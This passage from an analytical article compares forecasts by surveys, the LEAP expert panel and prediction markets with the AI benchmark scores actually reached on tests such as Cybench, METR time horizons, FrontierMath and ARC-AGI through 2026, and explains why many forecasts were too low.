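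On any of these counts, the scenario was far more accurate on computer use than on SWE-bench Verified, where the record score rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario's OSWorld forecast for August was slightly too high. The survey's forecast for December was too low, as CoACT-1 passed its median of 60% on 4 August, almost five months before the deadline.

By July 2026 the record on the revised version was 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, so scores may not be able to rise much further. XLANG Lab has since built OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI.

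### Cybench and its baseline

There is less doubt about which version of Cybench the forecasts covered, because the survey fixed the tasks in advance. The median forecast of 62% corresponds to about 25 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 that Anthropic ran, so the median forecast was seven or eight tasks too low, depending on whether the model would have solved the omitted task.

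The clearest cause of the 20-point miss is the starting score. Binksmith and colleagues gave it as 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, when it should have been the 45% that the US AI Safety Institute had measured for o1. How much of the miss this explains depends on how much respondents would have changed their forecasts if they had seen the right figure.

| What stays the same when the baseline rises to 45% | New forecast | Remaining miss |
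|---|---|---|
| The gain in points (27) | 72% | 10 points |
| The gain in log-odds (1.11) | 71% | 11 points |
| The share of unsolved tasks that systems learn to solve (42%) | 68% | 14 points |
| The ratio of forecast to baseline (1.77) | 80% | 2 points |

The last row is the least plausible because it assumes that scores grow by a constant factor, which cannot continue near 100%. The other rows suggest that the wrong baseline explains 6 to 10 points, roughly a third to a half of the miss. If we use the simple addition in the first row, the remaining log-odds error is 0.57, the same as on OSWorld, and Cybench no longer stands out as the survey's worst benchmark forecast.

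The missing score might have changed forecasts by more than this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an ordinary language model and o1 was a reasoning model, so a correct sheet would have shown a reasoning model leading by ten points. That would have given respondents a reason to expect faster progress as well as a higher starting point. OpenAI's own security test showed fast progress a few months later, with scores rising from 23% for o1 to 58% for o3 and 70% for Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports.

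### Other explanations for the Cybench miss

Epoch AI read the explanations given by a few dozen respondents and suggested two further causes. The first is that many argued only that the tasks looked hard, without extending past trends. The survey sheet could make the tasks seem hard or easy, and its facts were hard to turn into a percentage, since the fastest teams' times ranged from minutes to a full day and at least one team had solved every task.

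This explanation is partly an alternative to the faulty baseline. Respondents who judged the difficulty of the tasks and paid little attention to the current record would have given much the same forecast whether the sheet listed that record as 35% or 45%. If most respondents reasoned this way, correcting the baseline would have reduced the miss by less than the table suggests. However, the few dozen who explained their reasoning may not be typical of the 345 who answered, and even a rough guess about difficulty usually starts from some idea of what systems can already do.

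The second cause is that many respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on security benchmarks, because a high score suggests that a model could help with attacks and so invites scrutiny. This expectation had some basis. As of May 2025, nobody had publicly tested o3 on Cybench, and OpenAI was reporting results on its own test instead.

However, the question was about the best score of any system, so companies' caution could lower the result only if every company with a leading model withheld its scores and no outside tester published one. Anthropic was willing to publish, and outside testers could too, as the US AI Safety Institute had done for o1.

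The respondents' other answers also suggest that they did not expect complete secrecy. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium during 2025, which it did. Admitting to a medium risk is easier than publishing a score near the top of a benchmark, so respondents could have expected the first without the second. But the expectation of secrecy probably explains some of the lowest forecasts better than it explains the median.

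Forecasts from the small groups on the forecasting platforms do little to distinguish between these causes. On Metaculus, three forecasters at one point estimated 62.3%, almost the same as the survey's median. The last Metaculus estimate, from nine forecasters, was 82.6%, but this larger group may simply have seen the results. By 13 February 2025, seven traders in Manifold's cash-prize version had already put the midpoint of their distribution between 75% and 85%. But they had spread their bets fairly evenly over six ranges, and a perfectly even spread would have put the midpoint at 75%.

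## A standing expert panel: LEAP

The AI 2025 survey ran once, with volunteers. LEAP surveys largely the same people in repeated waves, and the Forecasting Research Institute picked its experts for their standing in the field. These experts have predicted benchmark scores less accurately than the AI 2025 volunteers. On hard programming problems, an AI system matched the median expert's forecast for 2030 soon after the panel's survey closed. Several of the panel's questions depend on small or changing sets of tasks, though, so it is easier to tell that a forecast was too low than by how much.

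### Members and method

At launch the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute wanted the kind of prominent expert policymakers would consult. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Most members of the public had been especially engaged in earlier studies, and the institute reweights their answers to match the US population.

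Not all panelists answer every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, collected responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

For a question with a numerical answer, panelists give a median forecast and a 25th and 75th percentile. A panelist who gives 9% as the 25th percentile sees a one-in-four chance that the outcome will be below 9%. The range between the two percentiles is a 50% interval, narrower than the 80% intervals in the AI 2025 survey. The "median expert" forecast is again the median of the experts' median forecasts. Panelists also explain their reasoning. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and their explanations averaged 92 words.

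The forecasters disagreed a lot, which a single median doesn't show. The institute attributed 49% of the total variation in the forecasts to individual forecasters' uncertainty and 51% to differences between forecasters.

LEAP questions can also have a wrong baseline, the fault that spoiled the Cybench question. When LEAP asked about the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, panelists saw a starting value of 2%. The study that supplied this value later gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%.

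Some of the panel's questions can't be settled by an outside measurement and depend on what panelists themselves will say years later. One of these asks whether AI progress by 2030 will be slow, moderate or rapid. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a forum user, titotal, argued that the institute had misdescribed what the answers to this question meant, and the institute revised its report. Benchmark questions don't depend on panelists' later answers, because someone else publishes the score.

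The institute plans to identify its most accurate panelists as questions resolve. So far it has mostly compared forecasts with results one question at a time, in the posts that announce each survey. One of the panelists made a broader comparison, which included his own forecasts, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026).

### LiveCodeBench Pro

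Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict the best accuracy that AI systems would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

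Even the benchmark's "easy" problems, rated up to 2000 for difficulty, take a world-class contestant about 15 minutes, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. The "hard" problems are rated above 3000, and 99.9% of contestants fail to solve them. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best model working without external tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, so the experts had some reason to expect slow progress.

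The hard set is also very small. A reader commented on the institute's post that it had 15 problems and that the four leading models had each solved exactly one when the survey began. Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the forecasts are easier to judge as the number of problems solved.

| Problems solved, out of 15 | Score | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | Best single model when the survey began |
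| 2 | 13.3% | Roughly the median expert's forecast for 2026 |
| 5 | 33.3% | GPT-5.2, and the median expert's forecast for 2030 |
| 8 | 53.3% | Todd's figure for the end of 2025 |
| 9 | 60% | Lowest 2030 forecast among the top quarter of superforecasters |

The median expert thus expected the best system to solve one more problem by the end of 2026 and another three by the end of 2030, but the total rose by four with a single model, GPT-5.2.

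If only one model had taken the test, luck would be an unlikely explanation for a score three problems above the forecast. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving each problem, independently of the others, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/15), or about 12 percentage points when *p* is 33%. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five of a given 15 about 5% of the time.

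But many models take the test, and the question is about the highest score. If ten models with a long-run rate of 14% took it and their results were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would solve five or more problems. Real models tend to succeed on the same problems, so the true chance is between 5% and 39%. GPT-5.2's score is therefore weaker evidence about how well models can program than it first appears.

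The forecast was still too low for the question the institute asked the panel. LiveCodeBench Pro's problems change over time, and a later set may be harder, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more even then. An unusually easy set could still raise the result, so panelists who had thought about this rule would have raised their forecasts.

The same reader objected that the gain was smaller than it looked, because the four leading models had already solved three different problems between them and GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by at least one model. That is a fair point about AI progress as a whole, but it doesn't justify the forecast, because the question was about the best single system, which had solved one. If several models can each solve a different hard problem, the next model may well solve more than one of them, which is a reason to forecast more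 than two.

The error on the 2026 forecast will be at least 19 points. In log-odds it will be at least +1.1, slightly more than the AI 2025 survey's error on Cybench. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would make the error much larger. It would also rule out luck, because a model with a long-run rate of 14% would solve eight of 15 problems less than once in 2,000 tries. His figure should be treated with some caution, since 53% was also the best score on the medium problems when the benchmark came out. His own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, which was well above the panel's average but still too low on either figure for the best score.

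Panelists had little chance to react to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December, nine days before the survey closed. The institute says the model's 33% score came after the close. Some panelists were therefore predicting that AI would take five years to reach a level on these problems that a model already on sale could reach.

### METR's time horizon

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR gives a model many software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 80%. A model with a three-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that would take a skilled person three hours.

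In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This made the public's median too low with almost eight months of the year left. The record had not yet reached the other two medians, which correspond to 3 hours 24 minutes and 3 hours 30 minutes. But the experts' median would prove too high only if the record rose by less than 10% in the rest of the year.

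Much of the problem was again an outdated baseline. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, presumably because Anthropic announced the model that month. A system with twice the listed horizon therefore probably existed before most panelists answered. The median expert expected the record to grow about 2.3-fold, which would have given a forecast of about 7 hours from a baseline of 3.1 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and in October he thought this was on track.

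Panelists also forecast when a model would first reach 80% success on tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Comparing the two forecasts shows how fast each group expected the horizon to double before and after the end of 2026.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Year of eight-hour tasks | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 2.4 to 3.2 years |
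| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

All three groups' answers imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would go from 3.4 to 8 hours by about September 2027. Panelists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, and a median date is often late because some people think the event may never happen. But a change in doubling time from seven months to around three years is so large that many experts probably answered the two questions without checking one against the other.

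METR may be unable to settle either question precisely. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model starts to fail, METR needs plenty of tasks longer than that. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, many curves fit its results about equally well.

Claude Mythos Preview has already reached that point. METR estimated its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 16 hours or more. If the horizon is exactly 16 hours, it is about 5.2 times the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length and therefore symmetrical, so the success rate would fall to 20% at 5.2 times 16 hours, or about 83 hours. To observe the lower part of the curve, METR would need tasks that take a person about two working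 weeks.

The 80% horizon is shorter and so easier to measure, but it comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon. If later models have curves of the same shape, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 17.5 hours, which is past METR's limit. Todd's 6 hours corresponds to about 31 hours, and the eight-hour mark to about 41. METR could probably still show that a new model had beaten the experts' forecast, but it would struggle to show by how much.

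### FrontierMath in 2030

In one of its first three surveys, all in 2025, the panel forecast the best FrontierMath score by 2030. The median expert predicted 75% and the median member of the public 50%. The institute also reported that 23% of experts expected saturation.

The 23% is the share of experts whose median forecast was a score of at least 90% on Tiers 1 to 3, which is how the institute defined saturation. It is not a probability of saturation, since an expert with a median of 80% might give saturation a 30% chance and still not be counted. Because many people choose round numbers, the institute calculated the share with and without forecasts of exactly 90%, and took the average. Among the public, the share was only 6%.

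By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version of these problems, beating the median expert's forecast more than four years early. According to Todd, the record reached 94% by September. He probably means Tiers 1 to 3, in which case AI systems have met the institute's definition of saturation on the corrected version.

On the original version, by contrast, even the median forecast of 75% was too high, because faulty problems probably capped scores at about 57%. Epoch AI found the faults only after the panelists had answered, so the corrected problems are a better test of what they had in mind. On those problems the median was much too low, but the question's deadline is 2030, so this should not yet be counted as an error.

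Forecasts for nearer dates were also too low. In 2025 Todd, who describes himself as more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that the record would be 32% at the end of 2026. The record on the original problems had already reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, despite the errors. About eight months before Todd's forecast, respondents to the AI 2025 survey had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. Many of them had answered just after o3 sharply raised the record, whereas panelists in mid-2025 had seen months of slower gains.

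Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also thought about gains in percentage points. He now argues that, at the bottom of the scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. The two rises are also close in log-odds, at 0.71 and 0.81. Measuring gains this way would also have helped on LiveCodeBench Pro, where the best system initially solved one problem in 15.

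### RE-Bench in the METR pilot

A smaller survey from August 2025, by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, produced more optimistic forecasts. It included eight people with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. Many of the 18 expected AI systems to saturate RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, by 2027.

They considered a scenario with a score of 1.4. One participant called this very likely and noted that 1.4 was about the average of the best human scores on the tasks. Another gave it at least a 50% chance, partly because developers would train their systems for a small, fixed set of tasks, even if unintentionally.

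Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 three months later. The record had risen by about 0.5 over 2025, so a further 0.27 by 2027 looks achievable, although gains should get harder as scores approach the benchmark's estimated ceiling of 1.82. The forecast is still open, and "many of 18 people" is too vague to score. METR warns that the sample was small and that its experts, only one of whom had a doctorate in computer science, do not represent AI experts in general.

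The pilot was mainly about whether AI could speed up its own development. Participants estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. The median was 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. When participants assumed that AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. A score above human level on RE-Bench would have changed their forecasts little, since many already expected it. One participant thought the test measured too little of the planning and originality that research requires. Participants could therefore forecast high RE-Bench scores without expecting AI research to accelerate.

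### ForecastBench

The panel has also forecast when AI systems will beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute generates some of the benchmark's questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes the rest from prediction platforms. In results the institute published on 23 February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this to happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

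Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the description of the superforecasters as optimistic. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells professional superforecasters' forecasts, but its evidence comes from the panelists' own explanations. Several superforecasters argued that an early win for AI would mean little. Many of the questions were about weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, and comparing it with AI forecasts on different questions required a statistical adjustment for difficulty. One respondent noted that with new systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually beat the human score by chance. Repeated attempts raise the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro in the same way.

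When Good Judgment wrote, superforecasters still had a clear lead over AI systems on the questions from prediction platforms. By July the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

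The institute describes this as parity rather than a win for AI. Its test for Cassi AI gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning the data are consistent with equal accuracy, and it acknowledges that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same criticism more forcefully, arguing that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

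A separate contest between AI systems and current human forecasters also ended nearly tied. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

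The panel was asked when AI would beat superforecasters, so parity does not settle the question. But the superforecasters' median of 2028 looks more plausible than the public's 2033, and all three medians will be too late if an AI system clearly outperforms superforecasters before 2028.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In LEAP's first three surveys, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Superforecasters did not differ significantly from the experts in 69% of comparisons, predicted less progress in 26% and predicted more in 4%. The experts' predictions differed little by profession. Of the institute's 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, 7.8% were significant at the 5% level, not much more than chance would produce.

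The superforecasters' greater caution fits their record on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. But on the panel's newer questions about AI capabilities, they have expected faster progress than the experts did. Their median dates for eight-hour software tasks and ForecastBench were two years earlier, and their median for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 was slightly higher.

In 2025 and again in 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average rating the most, from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century."

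Their forecasts are also higher for harmful outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

The public remains the most cautious group, and it differs from the experts more on distant forecasts. Its median time horizon for the end of 2026 was only 24 minutes shorter than the experts', but its median date for eight-hour tasks was seven years later. Everyone forecasting a few months ahead had the same recent record to start from, while a forecast for the 2030s depends much more on whether a person expects the trend to continue.

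## Abstraction puzzles and the forecasts for 2026

The AI 2025 survey had no question on ARC-AGI, a family of coloured-grid puzzles, although few scores rose faster. The best score on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was 3.0% in May 2025, 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July 2026. The nine-month rise from 3.0% to 84.6% was about four times as large, in log-odds, as SWE-bench Verified's gain over all of 2025.

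Forecasters on the prediction platforms mostly expected slower progress on abstraction puzzles than occurred, and some relied on scores that were already out of date. Among the forecasts for the end of 2026, those on research mathematics are already too low, while those on Epoch AI's general capability index could still turn out too high. Others were about task lengths that METR can no longer reliably measure.

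### Why ARC-AGI scores jump

Suppose a puzzle's rule is to keep only the largest of several blue shapes and colour it red. An answer counts only if every cell of the new grid is right, so a system that keeps the right shape but leaves it blue gets no credit.

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles often combine several rules, which makes all-or-nothing scoring harsher. A system that gets each step right 70% of the time solves fewer than 3% of ten-step puzzles. At 95% per step it solves about 60%, and at 98% about 82%. Real puzzles vary in length and their steps are not independent, but the arithmetic shows how steady improvement can produce a sudden rise in the score.

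A system can also check its own work on these puzzles. A guessed rule must turn the first grid of every example pair into the second, so the system can write its guess as a short program, run it on the examples, look at the mistakes and try again. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, linked the gains of 2025 to reasoning models and to these "refinement loops". It awarded $20,000 to Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer for a language model that improves its programs in this way and learns from its own attempts.

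Companies could add such loops to models that other firms had built. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reported 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles after tuning the prompt and code around OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The score was about 15 points above the previous best, and the system cost less than $8 a puzzle to run, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

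Anyone can study the public puzzles, so ARC Prize also tests systems on puzzles it does not publish. The best score on those at the end of 2025 was about 54%. The winner of the foundation's annual contest, which allowed entrants only about $0.42 of computing per puzzle, scored 24.03%. A forecast of 50% for "the best ARC-AGI-2 score in 2025" could therefore have been 25 points too low, four points too low or 26 points too high, depending on which of the three scores was used to judge it.

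### Forecasts for ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. According to the background in Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI Grand Prize be claimed*, open-source systems had levelled off near 53% before an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored roughly 75%, and roughly 88% with far more computing. OpenAI announced the o3 results on 20 December 2024.

The few forecasts that gave a date put it too late. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) opened in July 2024 and drew only four forecasters, whose median date was 8 July 2026. The question resolved to the day o3 was announced, more than 18 months before that median and six months before the forecast's lower quartile.

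Slightly more people answered a similar Metaculus question, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*. The median was February 2026 with six forecasters and 13 July 2025 with eleven. Metaculus still showed the July date on 3 January 2025, two weeks after the announcement. Some forecasters may not have updated by then, or they may have doubted that o3's expensive run would count.

That doubt was reasonable because some questions had a cost limit, so the same result could settle one question and leave another open. In Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached*, a trader argued that a deadline had passed without success because o3 had scored more than 85% at a cost well above the limit.

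### Forecasts for ARC-AGI-2

When o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, some readers took it as evidence that human-level AI was far away. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* argued that many people who expected such AI within five years would turn out to be wrong. Its author also wrote that he would not be surprised if the best score was still below 60% on 1 January 2026. The best score on the unpublished puzzles was six points below 60% on that date, but it rose to at least 60% within weeks.

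Traders on Manifold doubted that the top score would reach even 50% in 2025. In a market on that threshold, listed beside Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, they put the chance at 16% on 13 September, 6% on 29 October and 19% by 24 November. The best score on the unpublished puzzles ended the year at 54%. The traders were right to be doubtful if their market counted only contest entries, as the one beside it did. If it counted any system, they gave a 6% chance to something that happened within about two months.

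An outdated baseline may have affected a smaller market from the same September. Eleven traders in Manifold's *Google DeepMind announces a model that outperforms humans on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gave a 13% chance that Google DeepMind would pass 60%, the average person's score, by 15 January 2026. The market's description listed the best AI systems' scores as 1% to 3%. But by 1 August, the median forecast of 124 people in Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) was already 24% for the end of that month, even though their question was about contest entries that used very little computing. No system had passed 60% on the unpublished puzzles by the end of the year, so the traders were probably right about the deadline. By mid-February, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%.

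At least one participant in Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90%*, which had a deadline at the end of March 2026, failed to account for that result. With six weeks left and the market at 48%, an automated account put the chance below 5%. It took the record to be 54% and commented that a 36-point rise would be the largest in the benchmark's history. Another trader called the analysis outdated because Gemini's score had cut the remaining gap to about five points.

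The low estimate may still have been closer to the truth than the market price. Manifold's market stood at 32% on 7 March and 18% on 24 March, when a week remained and no qualifying score was above 90%. The market's creator had excluded software built specifically for ARC-AGI, which ruled out one way of reaching the required score.

A better test of foresight will come from the yearly forecasting contest that the blog Astral Codex Ten runs with Metaculus. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] What percent of the top 5 human average score* lists a question on the highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 as part of the contest. Under the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), the organisers rank entrants on the forecasts that stood on 17 January 2026, when the record was a little over half of the puzzles and most of the year was left.

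Later estimates on the same question are much less informative. The estimate was 92.7% on 4 June, as listed beside Metaculus' *In the following years, what will be the highest LLM scores*. It later reached 96.5% with 755 forecasters, and Metaculus put the middle half of the forecast at 94.4% to 98.3%. By then people were predicting only how many of the last few puzzles a system would solve.

Two related markets also run to the end of 2026. In one, Manifold traders on 17 June gave a 45% chance that someone would win ARC Prize's Grand Prize by then. A winner needs 85% on ARC-AGI-2 with an open-source system under the contest's cost limit, so scores from expensive commercial models do not count.

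The other market concerns ARC-AGI-3, a version of small games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. On 1 May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026* gave a 16% chance that a model would match the human baseline during the year. One commenter put the chance below 1%, and another asked how a model could reach a baseline of 100% in the seven months left.

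GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has made a "no" resolution much less certain. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare models. To resolve "yes", the market requires a score at or above the human baseline as the benchmark's creators evaluate it, so the choice of software could decide the outcome. Even 99.9% falls just short of a baseline of 100%, though ARC Prize has revised how it calculates the human figure.

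### The Metaculus question for September 2026

Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* drew 143 forecasters, more than most platform questions on benchmark scores. It asked for the best scores before September 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld-Verified (the revised version of the computer-use test), FrontierMath Tier 4 and the Vals Index, a composite score from the evaluation company Vals AI. With two weeks left, on 17 August, the estimates looked like this:

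| Benchmark | Estimate on 17 August 2026 | Record by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 91 | 92.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 87.4 | 90.2 |
| Vals Index | 81.9 | |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | annulled | 88 on the corrected problems |

Like the closing medians of 2024, these estimates are no evidence of foresight. Someone who copied July's figures could have been wrong only by the gains made in the last weeks. The group did slightly worse than that on ARC-AGI-2 and OSWorld-Verified. If the question counts the July records, its estimates were already 1.5 and 2.8 points too low.

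The most likely reason is that forecasters were neglecting the question. Metaculus already listed 143 forecasters on 20 June, so nobody new had joined in two months, and some existing forecasters had probably stopped updating their predictions. This kind of error reflects how closely people follow the news, and it should not count as another case of forecasters underestimating AI.

Forecasts from the spring would be a fairer test, though an easy one for ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 84.6%, so a forecast of a higher score could be off by at most about 15 points. FrontierMath Tier 4 left far more room for error. GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record of 38% in the first half of the year, and forecasters listed a news item about that model's FrontierMath score among the factors that raised their estimates.

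Metaculus annulled that part of the question, presumably because Epoch AI had replaced the problem set in June. A forecaster who started from 38% and expected a gain of 20 points would have predicted 58%, which is 30 points below Claude Fable 5's score on the corrected problems.

The result would have been different on the original problems. The corrections affected 19 of the 50. If every fault made the official answer wrong, a model could get credit for at most the other 31, or 62%. If Claude Fable 5 had solved 88% of those 31, it would have scored about 55% on the original set, and the same forecaster's prediction of 58% would have been about three points too high.

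Annulment was therefore defensible, but a tally of the resolved parts will now make the group seem accurate, because the parts that remain were close to their ceilings or easy to look up by the end. The timing of the annulment was also not pure chance, because Epoch AI found the errors with the help of AI systems at about the time such systems became able to solve most of the problems.

### Forecasts due on 31 December 2026

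The organisers of the AI 2025 survey ran another one for 2026, which closed on 25 January. According to AI Futures Project, respondents forecast benchmark scores, company revenue, the "uplift" that people get from AI and public opinion. Manifold has copies of three of the benchmark questions:

- the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4
- the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
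- the doubling time of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete

Two of the three have no maximum, so AI systems cannot saturate them in the way that they saturated FrontierMath Tier 4.

Manifold's prices come from a few dozen traders, who could keep trading after the survey closed, so they are not a substitute for the survey's medians. Ajeya Cotra published a better-documented set of forecasts on Planned Obsolescence in mid-January. In late 2025, a METR employee had also informally polled colleagues about what the time horizon would be at the end of 2026.

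The table shows where these forecasts stood in early October 2026. For the Manifold markets and the METR poll, the median is interpolated from the published probabilities.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median | Latest value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 (Cotra, January) | about 80% | 94% | already exceeded |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (Manifold, 23 February) | about 64% | 100% | already exceeded |
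| Epoch Capabilities Index (Cotra, January) | 169 | 167 | still open |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Manifold, 19 April) | about 174 | 167 | still open |
| ARC-AGI-2 (Metaculus, 4 June) | 92.7% | 92.5% in July | still open |
| Doubling time of METR's horizon (Manifold, 8 March) | about 3.9 months | depends on METR's last record | still open |
| METR 50% time horizon (Cotra, January) | 24 hours | at least 16 hours | no longer measurable |
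| METR 50% time horizon (METR staff, late 2025) | about 22 hours | at least 16 hours | no longer measurable |

### Mathematics: already exceeded

The 24 traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more and 9% to a score between 80% and 90%. The question resolves on an updated version of the benchmark if its difficulty is comparable. The corrected problems probably qualify, so these forecasts can still be scored, unlike those on the question Metaculus annulled. Unless Eli Lifland, who decides the resolution, rejects the recent scores because of cost or contamination, the traders' median was at least 24 points too low.

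Cotra's forecast of 80% on Tiers 1 to 3 is harder to judge. Faulty problems probably made that score unattainable on the uncorrected test, but the forecast is 14 points too low for the corrected one.

A fairer comparison applies the progress she expected to the corrected starting score. She forecast a rise from 40.7%, the record at the time, to 80%, which is a gain of 1.76 in log-odds. GPT-5.2 scored 67% on the corrected problems, and the same gain from there gives 92%. A system had reached 94% by September, so by this measure her forecast was nearly right, with three months to go. The traders' forecast for Tier 4 was less accurate by this measure, because the correction raised scores there by much less than better models did.

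By June, the answers to these questions were already clear. Traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* (2025) gave about a 99% chance that scores would reach at least 80% on both sets.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index: still open

Single benchmarks saturate or break, so the Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' results on 37 benchmarks. In simplified form, it assumes that a model with capability *C* scores 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))) on a benchmark with difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The log-odds of a score are then *a*(*C* − *D*), which rises linearly with capability. Epoch AI estimates *C*, *D* and *a* together for all the models and benchmarks.

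Cotra's forecast of 169 was close to a straight extension of the trend. Gemini 3 Pro held the record at 154, and she noted that the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She calculated that an index of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, then lowered that to 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top. This conversion no longer holds for the corrected problems, on which a model has scored 94% although the index has not yet reached 169.

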